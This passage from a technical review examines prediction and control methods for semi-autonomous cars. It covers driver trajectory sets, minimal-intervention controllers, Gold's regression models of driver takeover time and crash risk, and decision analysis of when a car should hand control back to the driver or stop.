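Here $N_T$ is the number of new trajectories and $\Delta_j$ is the set predicted for trajectory $j$. Precision measures how much smaller the set is than $\mathcal{R}(v_j)$, a generic reachable set that depends only on the car's speed:

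$$P=\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{j=1}^{N_T}\left(1-\frac{\lambda(\Delta_j)}{\lambda(\mathcal{R}(v_j))}\right)$$

A precision of 0 means the data have not narrowed the prediction at all, and a precision close to 1 means the set has shrunk almost to a single path. Either score is easy to maximise alone, because a huge set contains every path and a tiny one is very precise.

### A thousand lane changes from ten drivers

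The test data consisted of 1,000 lane changes by ten people on a simulated two-lane, one-way road. They tried to hold a speed of 15 to 20 m/s among one to three other vehicles. In some runs the car ahead slowed down, so the driver had to brake or change lanes, depending on the space in the other lane.

The researchers took the driver's turn signal as the moment when lane keeping became lane changing. They then trained a classifier, a support vector machine, to find this transition from the surrounding traffic, so that the system could recognise the mode without waiting for the signal. Each mode had its own sets:

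| Share of trajectories kept (α) | Lane keeping: accuracy | Lane keeping: precision | Lane changing: accuracy | Lane changing: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

With every trajectory kept, the method does well for lane keeping. The set is on average 64% smaller than the generic one and still contains 98% of new trajectories. For lane changing, it is only 11% smaller and misses 16% of new ones. Drivers start lane changes at different moments and steer more or less sharply, so the trajectories spread across most of the generic set, and 1,000 examples do not cover all the variation.

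The 90% sets ($\alpha=0.9$) missed 28% of new lane-keeping trajectories and 32% of new lane-changing ones, so $\alpha$ is not the probability that a set will contain a new trajectory. One reason is that the method looks for the smallest region that fits the recorded trajectories, so its boundaries run along the edges of the ones it keeps. A new trajectory counts as a miss if it crosses a boundary at any moment. The classifier can also choose the wrong mode, and the prediction then comes from the wrong set.

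A designer could instead choose $\alpha$ by checking accuracy on new trajectories. A value between 0.9 and 1 would give 90% accuracy for lane keeping, but no value would for lane changing, because even the set that drops nothing reaches only 84%. The results support the abstract's claim of "high accuracy" over long horizons for lane keeping at $\alpha=1$, but not for the smaller sets that are the method's main attraction.

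The paper also reports the size of the misses as a cumulative error, which is the total distance between a trajectory and the set while the trajectory is outside it. For lane keeping, this rose only from 0.14 m to 0.17 m when $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.9, even though the share of misses rose from 2% to 28%. Most of the new misses must have been narrow, so a small safety margin around the set might cover many of them. For lane changing, the cumulative error rose from 0.99 m to 1.49 m, which is too much for a small margin. The controller gets further chances because it makes new predictions as the car moves, but each one leaves less time for a gentle correction.

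The lane-changing sets describe typical behaviour much better than unusual behaviour. At $\alpha=0.7$ the set contained 66% of new trajectories, and at 0.5 it contained 48%, both close to the intended share. The large shortfall occurs at the highest values of $\alpha$, where the set has to include unusual lane changes. A test on artificial data from a normal distribution gave a similar pattern, with the method recovering the range within one standard deviation well but making some error at two standard deviations.

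That is a serious weakness in a safety system, because the trajectories that the method drops may be the ones that lead to a crash. In the invented example above, the method discarded the drift out of the lane, the only one of the ten movements that a controller would need to correct. The remaining predicted set fits safely inside the lane, so the controller does nothing. If the method kept the drift, the set would cover more of the road, and the controller would also correct drivers who were never going to drift. Lowering $\alpha$ therefore reduces needless corrections but tends to hide dangers.

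Some dropped trajectories are noise, such as a lane change mislabelled as lane keeping. The optimisation cannot separate these from genuine but rare behaviour, because it selects trajectories only by how much space they take up. Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it removes extreme steering first, and that it favours trajectories in which the car slows down, because these cover less distance. Most of the errors were in the forward direction, so the set is least reliable about braking, which matters a great deal when the car ahead has just slowed.

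The researchers also point out that the method depends on identifying the mode correctly. If the classifier divides the data badly, the sets will probably be uninformative. An unusual event may also not belong to any mode in the data. A driver swerving around a fallen ladder is neither keeping a lane nor changing lanes in the ordinary sense, but the classifier has to label the maneuver as one or the other.

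The method allows a separate model for each person, which would handle differences between drivers better. But 1,000 lane changes from ten people is only about 100 each, if they contributed equally. A 90% set can leave out ten of a driver's 100 lane changes, and something the driver does once in 1,000 lane changes will probably not appear in the data. Estimating such small probabilities requires other methods, such as simulating large numbers of drivers.

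### Controllers that rely less on past trajectories

Robust control also uses a predicted set, but computes it from an equation with a bounded error. *Robust Predictive Control for semi-autonomous vehicles with an uncertain driver model* applies this to lane keeping and obstacle avoidance through model predictive control, in which the software plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. The equation describes how the driver normally steers, and the error term allows for departures from that behavior. The controller looks for the smallest intervention that keeps the car safe for every error within the bound.

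Such an equation can keep the set small over a long horizon because it includes the driver's own corrections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver starts at the lane centre, removes a fifth of any sideways error at each time step and adds a new error of up to 0.1 m. The total error can never exceed

$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.8}=0.5\ \text{m}$$

however far ahead the controller looks. If the driver stops correcting, the errors simply add up, and the car could be 2 m off course after 20 steps. So the small set is valid only while the driver is still steering. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel is outside the model, and the guarantee no longer holds.

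The Berkeley thesis *An Integrated Framework for Planning and Control of Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* also tested this type of controller in a passenger car. The controller estimates a driver's normal behaviour from observation and corrects steering and braking when the car risks leaving the road. It is always active, so it has no separate emergency mode. In the tests, it detected and prevented road departures while avoiding unnecessary interventions. Another variant replaces the fixed error bound with probabilities. *Steer with Me* (2020) describes it as adding the smallest steering correction that satisfies limits on leaving the lane.

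A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) went further and did without a forecast of the driver. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, present a planner that controls both steering and acceleration and looks about nine seconds ahead. It minimises a cost with two parts:

$$J(t)=\beta\,w(t)\,J_{\text{driver}}+\bigl(1-w(t)\bigr)\,J_{\text{path}}$$

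$J_{\text{driver}}$ grows as the plan departs from the driver's current steering angle and acceleration. $J_{\text{path}}$ rewards smooth progress along the road. The weight $w(t)$ falls to 0.1 after half a second, while $\beta$ is large, so the driver's command has most influence at the start of the plan and the path cost dominates later. The planner has to satisfy the safety limits whatever the driver does. It keeps the car outside an ellipse around every other vehicle, and each ellipse gets larger the further ahead the planner plans.

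The MIT researchers tested the planner in 50 randomly generated simulations of a left turn across traffic. They gave it deliberately unsafe inputs that would have caused crashes without it, and it avoided every collision. When an aggressive driver tried to accelerate into the junction, the planner stopped the car and let the driver go once a large enough gap appeared. With a calm driver, its output stayed close to the driver's own inputs. Fifty runs without a crash are encouraging but cannot rule out rare failures. A planner that failed in 5% of such situations would still have about an 8% chance of getting through 50 without a collision.

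The MIT planner does not predict what the driver will do, so it can override a bad command when the command arrives, even when the driver behaves unusually. But it corrects late. Schwarting and colleagues say that the planned path snaps into place shortly before the car reaches a safety limit, whereas the Berkeley researchers wanted to predict the driver so that they could correct earlier and more gently. The planner also needs accurate information about everything else on the road. In the tests it received the positions of other vehicles and an estimate of how uncertain their movements were. It would not have helped in Tempe if it had relied on Uber's software, which detected the pedestrian but failed to predict that she would cross.

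Minimal intervention also works for several cars at once. *An Algorithm for Supervised Driving of Cooperative Semi-Autonomous Vehicles (Extended)* (2017) describes a supervisor for cars on conflicting paths, such as at a junction. The supervisor checks whether the drivers' commands are safe together and, if not, replaces them with the closest safe commands.

Later work looked for ways to use a prediction without trusting it completely. *Uncertainty-Aware Driver Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (2019) adds a learned estimate of how accurate each prediction method will be at different times ahead. A controller could use this estimate to rely on the driver model when confidence is high and on a more cautious rule when it is low, although the estimate may itself be wrong in situations unlike its training data. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*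 (2020) returns to worst-case reasoning but makes it less conservative by sorting predicted trajectories into driving modes and giving each mode its own limit on what a car might do. The safety guarantee then holds only with a probability that depends on the confidence of the prediction.

All of these controllers also have to work with drivers who notice the corrections. Bajcsy warns in *Communication and decision making between the human driver and autonomous driver* that drivers tend to abuse or reject a system that does not behave as they expect. A driver who finds that the car always steers back from the lane edge may pay less attention, while one who finds the corrections annoying may fight them or switch the system off. In either case, trajectories recorded before the driver had the system would no longer reliably show how that person drives with it.

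## The Munich models of takeover time and crash risk

The Berkeley controller could extrapolate from the driver's own steering, but the driver isn't steering while a Level 3 car drives itself. In a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance* (2016), Christian Gold instead predicted takeover performance from the situation. Gold fitted regression equations to 753 takeovers by 203 people in driving simulators, so that a designer could estimate, without a new experiment, how a group of drivers would cope with a takeover.

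### One emergency, six experiments

All six of Gold's experiments used the same kind of emergency. The car drives itself along a motorway at 120 km/h until a broken-down vehicle blocks its lane, and a warning sound and a visual signal then prompt the participant to take over. The participant cannot see the obstacle before this request, because either another car hides it or it has not yet appeared in the simulation. With a time budget of seven seconds, the obstacle is about 233 m away at the moment of the request.

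Gold varied six factors. The letters in the table are the symbols used in the equations below.

| Factor | Values in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Time budget, $B$ | 5, 7 or 7.78 seconds; automatic braking extended some 5-second budgets to about 5.5 or 6.1 |
| Traffic density, $D$ | 0, 10, 20 or 30 vehicles per km |
| Lane, $G$ | 1 (right), 2 (centre) or 3 (left) |
| Takeovers so far, including this one, $N$ | 2 to 20 |
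| Age, $A$ | 19 to 79 years |
| Task, $L$ | 0 (a spoken guessing game that stands in for a phone call), 1 (no task), 2 (a visual task operated by hand), 3 (a memory task), 4 (filling gaps in a text) or 5 (a mainly manual task) |

Traffic had a large effect. With 30 vehicles per kilometre in the neighbouring lanes, participants braked harder, came closer to a collision and crashed more often than on an empty road. In a later experiment, participants did worse with 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre than with none, but the results for 10 and 20 did not differ significantly. The tasks had smaller effects than Gold had expected.

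### The equations

Gold's final equation for takeover time $T$, in seconds, is

$$\begin{aligned}T =\ & 2.068+0.329B-0.147(G-1.936)^2-0.006(D-15.667)^2\\ &-0.571\ln N+0.000212(A-46.235)^2\end{aligned}$$

A second equation predicts the minimum TTC, which is the smallest time to collision that occurs during the manoeuvre. It measures how close the driver came to crashing, and a collision counts as zero:

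$$\begin{aligned}\text{TTC}_{\min} =\ & -3.326+0.554B-0.123(G-1.5)^2+0.0021(D-26.420)^2\\ &+0.413\ln N+0.175L+0.008A\end{aligned}$$

Gold later split this into one equation for drivers who did not brake and one for drivers who did:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{TTC}_{\text{no brake}} =\ & -4.283+0.699B+0.0043(D-17.518)^2+0.521\ln N+0.148L\\ \text{TTC}_{\text{brake}} =\ & -3.584+0.513B-0.082(G-1.314)^2+0.0022(D-26.086)^2\\ &+0.425\ln N+0.243L+0.019A\end{aligned}$$

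The probability of a crash comes from a logistic regression, which keeps the result between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{crash})=\frac{1}{1+e^{z}},\qquad z=4.108-0.360D+0.007D^2+1.275\ln N$$

A larger $z$ means a lower risk. (The thesis prints $N$ instead of $\ln N$ in this equation, but its own predictions require the logarithm.)

Each extra second of time budget adds 0.33 seconds to the takeover time and 0.55 seconds to the minimum TTC. Drivers therefore use part of the extra time before they act, but still end up further from a collision. Takeover time is longest at about 16 vehicles per kilometre. According to Gold, drivers in moderate traffic have to work out whether they can change lanes, whereas in very dense traffic they see at once that they have to brake. Practice helps most at the beginning, because takeover time falls with the logarithm of the number of takeovers. Drivers save the same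 0.4 seconds between the second and fourth takeovers as between the fourth and eighth.

Surprisingly, the sign of the task term implies that drivers with more demanding tasks stay further from a collision. This is weak evidence that demanding tasks make drivers safer. Gold ranked the tasks partly by how well drivers performed after them, which is why the guessing game ranks below having no task. Some tasks also appeared only in the experiment with the most practice, so the apparent effect of the task may be an effect of practice.

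The crash equation has no term for the time budget, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how many crashes a longer warning would prevent. Gold tested such a term, but its effect was not statistically significant, probably because the data contained only 35 crashes and the experiments did not cover every combination of factors.

### One prediction worked through

Take a 30-year-old in the centre lane who is doing the visual task, has taken over once before and gets seven seconds' notice, with ten vehicles per kilometre around the car. In the order of the terms above, the equations give

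$$\begin{aligned}T &= 2.068+2.303-0.001-0.193-0.396+0.056 = 3.84\ \text{s}\\ \text{TTC}_{\min} &= -3.326+3.878-0.031+0.566+0.286+0.350+0.240 = 1.96\ \text{s}\\ z &= 4.108-3.600+0.700+0.884 = 2.09\\ P(\text{crash}) &= \frac{1}{1+e^{2.09}} \approx 0.11\end{aligned}$$

The separate equations give a minimum TTC of 1.9 seconds if this driver brakes and 1.5 seconds if not. On an empty road, the same driver would take over in 2.56 seconds, with a minimum TTC of 2.86 seconds and a crash probability of 0.7%.

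The predicted crash risk is 11% even though the predicted takeover time of 3.84 seconds is well within the seven-second budget, partly because the driver still has to avoid the obstacle after taking over. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 120 km/h needs 69 m to stop, so the driver has to be braking fully within 4.9 seconds of the request, only 1.1 seconds after the predicted takeover time. A driver who is not braking fully by then has to steer around the obstacle, and some of Gold's participants hit a car in the next lane while trying.

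### How well the equations predict

The takeover-time equation explains 43% of the variance in Gold's data, with a typical error of 0.81 seconds. The single equation for minimum TTC explains 51%, with a typical error of 1.08 seconds. Gold reports an area under the curve of 0.91 for the crash equation, which means that if we pick one takeover that ended in a crash and one that did not, the equation gives the higher risk to the one that crashed 91% of the time.

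Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between people. When Gold gave each driver a personal offset in an earlier version of the takeover-time model, the explained variance rose from 35% to 57%. The published equations include only two personal characteristics, age and practice, and Gold concludes that the equations predict groups better than individuals. That limits their use in a car that has to time its takeover request to suit its driver.

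Gold's handling of outliers is reasonable for describing a typical driver, but it makes the model less informative about slow drivers, who matter most for safety. The final fit gives less weight to takeovers that are far from the prediction, which raised the explained variance from 35% to 43%. But four of the six takeovers with the most influence on the earlier fit were very late responses that ended in a crash. Gold also excluded the one participant who did not notice the request.

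To validate the equations, Gold ran a new experiment with 30 participants and compared the predictions with its results and those of four published experiments, by Lorenz and colleagues (2014), Zeeb and colleagues (2015), Kerschbaum and colleagues (2015) and Hergeth and colleagues (2016). The five experiments provided 729 takeovers for checking the predictions of takeover time.

| Experiment | Mean takeover time, measured | Mean takeover time, predicted | Crashes, measured | Crashes, predicted |
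|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, empty road | 2.54 s | 1.95 s | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Gold, 10 vehicles per km | 3.01 s | 3.24 s | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Lorenz | 2.92 s | 2.54 s | 0% | 0.7% |
| Zeeb | 1.88 s | 1.75 s | 28.1% | 24.5% |
| Kerschbaum | 2.64 s | 2.30 s | 0% | 0.25% |
| Hergeth, no practice takeovers | 2.55 s | 2.85 s | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Hergeth, two practice takeovers | 2.28 s | 2.36 s | 0% | 0.3% |

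The predicted means are all within 0.6 seconds of the measured ones. Zeeb's experiment is the most convincing test, because that team had no connection with Gold and used time budgets of only 4.15 to 5.15 seconds in dense traffic. Lorenz, by contrast, had helped design three of Gold's experiments. Zeeb's is also the only experiment with enough crashes to test the crash equation properly. In most of the others, crashes were so rare that any equation predicting a low risk would have done well.

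Gold was less successful at predicting what drivers would do. In Lorenz's experiment, the model predicted that 32% of drivers would brake, but 58% did. In the journal version of this work, *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, Gold, Happee and Bengler (2017) similarly judge the models accurate for takeover time, TTC and crashes but only moderately good for braking.

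### What 129 studies found

Gold's equations come from one type of emergency, so a broader set of experiments is a useful check on them. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The strongest evidence comes from comparisons within the same study, where the researchers changed one factor and held the rest constant:

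| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |

The traffic figure comes from five or fewer studies. So does another large effect, in which a sound or vibration made drivers about 1.4 seconds faster than a purely visual request did.

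Zhang and colleagues also fitted a single model to all 520 means. Its baseline is a Level 3 driver with a hands-free visual task, an audible request, an urgent situation and no other traffic to consider. The model predicts a mean of 2.15 seconds for this driver. Holding a device raises the prediction to 2.71 seconds, and having to consider other road users raises it to 2.58. If the situation is not urgent, the prediction is 3.43 seconds.

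These results broadly support Gold's choice of time budget, traffic and practice as the main factors. They also help explain why Gold's tasks made so little difference, since a visual task that leaves the hands free adds only about 0.3 seconds. Putting down a device and moving the arms back to the wheel seems to take longer than understanding the request. Neither project found a clear disadvantage for older drivers, perhaps because they respond more cautiously.

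Drivers also take longer when nothing forces them to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people to resume control in a simulator when there was no hazard. Those reading a newspaper responded more slowly than those monitoring the automation, and their times varied more. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The wait for a request was 30 to 45 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, so people sometimes took a very long time even when they could expect a request within a minute.

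A driver who took 25.7 seconds may have been able to respond faster, but with no hazard ahead, had little reason to stop reading mid-sentence. Takeover time therefore reflects willingness as well as ability. An emergency study would underestimate how long drivers take to resume control for a routine motorway exit, and Eriksson and Stanton's range would overstate how long they need in an emergency.

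Gold's equation also stops working for long time budgets, because it adds a third of a second to the predicted takeover time for every extra second of budget, without limit. Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which the mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an eleven-second budget, then fell to 3.08 seconds with a fifteen-second budget. Gold expected the effect to level off and had data only for budgets between 5 and 7.78 seconds.

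### Why the spread matters more than the mean

Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically skewed towards slow responses. As an illustration, suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Let the median be 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms be 0.5. The share of drivers who take more than ten seconds is then

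$$P(T>10)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 10-\ln 3}{0.5}\right)=1-\Phi(2.41)\approx 0.008$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. So about 0.8% of drivers exceed ten seconds, a period that also appears in some vehicle rules. A study of 50 people would have a 67% chance of including none of them. Researchers would need about 370 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

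If the standard deviation of the logarithms rises to 0.6, the mean takeover time increases only from 3.4 to 3.6 seconds, but the share of drivers who take more than ten seconds nearly triples to 2.2%. If the mean rose to 3.6 seconds while that standard deviation stayed the same, the share would be only 1.1%.

The share of drivers who take more than ten seconds to take over depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its standard deviation. The first distribution above has a mean of 3.4 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.013% of drivers above ten seconds, about one-sixtieth of the share in the first distribution.

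Zhang and colleagues found that studies with longer mean takeover times also had larger standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.82. They take this as a sign that the mean is informative about the tail. The correlation suggests that conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times more variable, but it cannot show how many drivers are extremely late. The researchers say that extreme responses, such as those of a sleeping driver, may cause accidents, and that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget. They recommend that future studies publish every takeover time instead of only the mean and standard deviation.

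### A fast takeover can be a bad one

A takeover time does not show whether the driver's first input began a careful lane change or was panicked braking. In Gold's first experiment, drivers with a five-second time budget took over after 2.10 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 seconds for those with seven. The faster group braked more and handled the situation worse. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a similar result from Sanghavi and colleagues, whose drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven.

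A designer who tried only to minimise takeover time might therefore choose a shorter warning, which would make drivers faster and takeovers more dangerous. Measures such as minimum TTC avoid this mistake, but they can favour hard braking. When Gold's group compared drivers with average ages of 23 and 67, both groups took over about equally quickly, but the older drivers braked harder and kept a longer minimum TTC, so they performed better by that measure. Hard braking can also be uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind, neither of which minimum TTC measures. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover quality and no generally accepted standard for choosing between them.

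### What simulator drivers expect

Volunteers in a takeover experiment know that something is likely to happen. Gold's automated drives lasted only a few minutes, whereas vigilance tends to decline after 5 to 15 minutes. An owner of a Level 3 car might go weeks without a takeover request and have no reason to expect one. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate a request took over about half a second sooner, although few studies had tested this.

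Participants also learn what to do from repeated trials. Of the 129 studies, 92 used the same participants in more than one condition. Every participant in Gold's data had already practised at least one takeover, so the equations have to extrapolate to a driver's first, which is the one that matters most for a new owner. For the driver in the worked example, they predict a crash risk of 23% on the first takeover, 11% on the second and 5% on the fourth.

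Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether the extrapolation is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Gold's equation predicts that the second takeover will be 0.4 seconds faster than the first, while Zhang and colleagues found an average difference of one second, which suggests that first takeovers are slower than the equation implies. But in Hergeth's experiment, people without practice took back control 0.3 seconds faster than predicted.

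Gold also recruited participants mainly around the university and among BMW employees, so they were not a cross-section of drivers. None of the experiments covered sleepiness, alcohol, bad weather or driving at night. The simulated traffic did not make way for participants who changed lanes, though real drivers might. Gold warns against treating the simulator's crash rates as estimates for real roads and considers the equations more reliable for comparing situations.

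Real cars may also give far less warning than Gold's simulators did. In tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left the lane. That is a tenth of the shortest request interval in Gold's experiments, and hardly anyone could respond in time.

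## Choosing when to hand back control: a decision-analysis system and adaptive warning times

Whether a car should request a takeover depends on the predicted crash risk (such as Gold's 11%), what else the car could do, and how bad each outcome would be. Decision analysis combines these by comparing the average consequences of each action.

### When stopping beats a request

Suppose that a Level 3 car is nearing the limit of its automation and can either request a takeover or carry out a minimal-risk stop. On an invented scale, a failed takeover costs 100 units, a stop costs 0.5 and a successful takeover costs nothing. If the takeover fails with probability $p$, a request costs $100p$ on average, so it is the better choice only if

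$$p<\frac{\text{cost of a stop}}{\text{cost of a failed takeover}}=\frac{0.5}{100}=0.5\%$$

The threshold moves a long way when the costs change:

| Situation (invented) | Cost of a failed takeover | Cost of a stop | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear shoulder available | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Stop in a live motorway lane | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Slow traffic, minor damage likely | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
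| People on the road ahead | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.05% |

In Gold's example, stopping looks better than asking the driver to take over, even if stopping in a live lane carries a loss of 5 units. The 11% crash risk carries an expected loss of 11 units, and the car could stop within the available 233 m by braking fairly gently, at about 2.4 m/s².

Underestimating the probability of failure can do far more harm than overestimating it. If the model predicts a 0.3% chance of failure and the true figure is 1%, the car issues a request with an expected loss of 1 unit, when stopping would have meant a loss of 0.5. If the model predicts 1% and the true figure is 0.3%, the car stops, and the loss is 0.5 instead of an expected 0.3. With these values, an overestimate can add at most 0.5 units of loss per occasion, while an underestimate can add up to 99.5. The car should therefore be cautious when the estimate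 is rough, although few people would buy a car that kept stopping on motorways.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.5% would also take about 600 comparable takeovers with no failures. Gold's entire data set had only about a quarter more takeovers than that.

A car with enough time can also issue a request and stop only if the driver does not respond. Suppose that 3% of drivers do not respond, that the late stop costs 1 unit because the car has to brake harder, and that another 0.2% take over and crash. The average cost is

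$$0.03\times 1+0.002\times 100=0.23$$

which is less than the 0.5 for stopping immediately. But if waiting for the driver uses up the time needed to stop, the 3% crash as well, and the average cost rises to 3.2. So the right decision for the same driver can change with the time available.

### A controller that compares driving modes

*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) describes a controller for Level 3 and Level 4 cars that makes a similar comparison throughout a trip. It has an autonomous mode, a manual mode and an emergency mode, in which the car heads for a safe spot and stops as fast as possible.

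The controller forecasts the next few seconds, for example in ten steps of half a second. It estimates the probability that the car will leave its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (such as road type, weather and speed) in which the automation can work. It also forecasts the surroundings, including other vehicles and obstacles, and the driver's state. The driver's state is hidden, so the controller infers it from signs such as blinking, using Bayes' rule:

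$$P(\text{distracted}\mid\text{sign})\propto P(\text{sign}\mid\text{distracted})\times P(\text{distracted})$$

In the researchers' simulation, an aware driver on a clear road has a 15% chance of becoming distracted in the next time step. The highest blink reading occurs 70% of the time when the driver is distracted and 10% of the time when the driver is aware. If the controller starts out certain that the driver is aware and then receives this reading, the probability of distraction becomes

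$$\frac{0.15\times 0.7}{0.15\times 0.7+0.85\times 0.1}=0.55$$

A second such reading raises it to 0.91, because distracted drivers in the simulation usually stay distracted.

The controller then scores each mode. A utility function gives a number to each possible future, taking into account safety, comfort, travel time and fuel. The expected utility of a mode $d$ is the average of these numbers, weighted by the forecast probabilities:

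$$\psi(d)=\sum_{\text{futures}}P(\text{future})\times u(d,\text{future})$$

While the car is driving itself, the controller uses the scores as follows:

1. If the car is unlikely to leave its design domain, it stays in autonomous mode.
2. If the car is likely to leave it and manual mode scores at least as well as autonomous mode, the controller issues a takeover request.
3. If the car is likely to leave it and autonomous mode scores better, the controller starts an emergency stop.

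This procedure never compares stopping the car with requesting a takeover. If manual driving scores slightly better than autonomous driving, the controller requests a takeover, even when both are dangerous and stopping would be safer. Scoring the emergency mode as well would fix this.

Warnings are separate from requests. The controller can warn the driver that the car is approaching its limits, that the driver seems distracted or sleepy, or that the car, the surroundings or the driver's behaviour has changed unexpectedly. Each warning has an ordinary and a critical level. A warning can get the driver to look up before the car needs to hand over control.

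Drivers differ, so the controller compares each takeover with its prediction and updates the probability that this driver will do worse than expected. If it starts with no information and the driver underperforms in $h$ of $n$ takeovers, the estimate is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Three poor takeovers out of four give 0.67, and the controller can become more cautious as this number rises. Because four takeovers provide little evidence, Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest also issuing requests in harmless situations to learn more about a driver's ability, though this would interrupt people when no takeover is needed.

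### Why the simulated drivers crashed

The researchers tested the controller on a simulated single-lane road made up of cells, some of which contained a rock or a puddle. The penalty was 100 units for hitting a rock and 10 for skidding on a puddle, while speed and time in autonomous mode earned small rewards. An aware driver took one time step to respond to a request and a distracted driver took three. The simulation covered 1,000 trips of 1,000 cells each.

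Every crash happened in manual mode with a distracted driver. The controller contributed to these crashes by giving those drivers control or leaving them with it, although Ríos Insua and colleagues attribute the crashes to human error and not to the self-driving features. The test version could hand control to a driver whose probability of distraction was as high as 0.9, and it took control back early only when that probability passed 0.75. With the illustrative costs above, a driver who is 60% likely to be distracted should receive control only if distracted drivers fail less than about 0.8% of the time, even if aware drivers never fail.

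The researchers also ran the simulation with different thresholds, so that the system required stronger evidence of a hazard before making a request and took back control once the probability of distraction passed 0.5. Crashes and skids fell substantially, although the simulated drivers were no better than before. The researchers set all of these thresholds by hand and left optimising them to future work.

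The test was also easier than real driving because the controller was given the exact probabilities that governed the driver's distraction and blinking, although it had to learn how often rocks and puddles appeared. The simulation therefore cannot show how well the controller would work with an inaccurate driver model.

### Updating the forecast while the driver responds

Hwang's University of Washington thesis, *Take-Over Time Modeling and Prediction for Conditional Driving Automation* (2020), used the driver's head movements after a takeover request to predict how much longer the driver would take to resume control.

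Hwang's method is a hidden semi-Markov model. It assumes that the driver passes through a fixed sequence of hidden states between the request and the takeover. Each state has typical head positions, which the model uses to estimate the driver's current state. How long the driver spends in a state follows a normal distribution, and the driver can only move forward to the next state. If the driver has spent time $t_s$ in state $s$, and the takeover is state $N$, the predicted remaining time is

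$$R=(\mu_s-t_s)+\sum_{i=s+1}^{N-1}\mu_i$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average duration of state $i$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver passes through two states before taking over, which last 0.7 and 0.6 seconds on average. At the takeover request, the predicted takeover time is 1.3 seconds. If the driver's head movement indicates after 0.4 seconds that the second state has just begun, the predicted remaining time is 0.6 seconds, so the predicted total falls to 1.0 seconds.

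The formula works badly for a driver who stalls. If the driver is still in the first state after one second, it gives $-0.3+0.6=0.3$ seconds remaining, and this number keeps falling even if the driver does nothing. But a driver who has done nothing for a long time will often take even longer.

The data came from 34 people who each made 12 takeovers during a 25-minute drive in a simulator. They typed six-letter words on a touchscreen and wore a headband with a motion sensor while the car followed another vehicle, which slowed down at each takeover. Hwang judged that drivers had anticipated four of the takeovers and removed them, leaving 404. Takeover times ranged from 0.74 to 3.22 seconds, with a mean of 1.48.

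On 102 takeovers that Hwang had not used to fit the hidden semi-Markov model, its predictions were off by 0.269 seconds on average. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was off by 0.282 seconds, and linear regression by 0.341. These figures average predictions made at 11 moments between the request and the takeover. The predictions of both the hidden semi-Markov model and XGBoost tended to get worse as more data came in, even though the main reason for using Hwang's model was that it could update its predictions.

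The reported accuracy also depends on information that a car would not have. Hwang fitted a three-state model to takeovers in which the driver acted before facing the road, and a five-state model to takeovers in which the driver faced the road first. When the car requests a takeover, nobody knows which kind it will be, so the car cannot choose the right model.

Hwang's model may have been no more accurate than a simple countdown for the larger group, the 262 takeovers in which the driver acted before facing the road. These takeovers averaged 1.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of only 0.20 to 0.26 seconds within clusters of similar drivers. If the times were roughly normal, counting down from 1.33 would be off by about 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 0.246 for the model. Times in the other group varied much more, so the model's error of 0.360 seconds was probably an improvement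 over a countdown.

The model's 95% uncertainty intervals were too narrow. They contained the true value only 86.7% of the time when the driver acted before facing the road, and 59.7% of the time when the driver faced the road first. A controller that needs to distinguish a 0.3% chance of failure from a 1% chance cannot rely on them.

Hwang also looked for differences between drivers, but 12 takeovers per person were too few to fit individual models. Grouping drivers with similar head movements and updating a model for each group brought no significant improvement. In a separate test, in which 16 drivers responded to a voice system, tuning the model's structure for each person reduced the error only from 0.55 to 0.51 seconds. It remains unclear whether a takeover model would benefit from learning one driver's habits. More recently, *From prediction to prevention* (2026) combined mental workload,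 driving style and current driving risk to predict takeover times, using data from 44 people on simulated expressway ramps.

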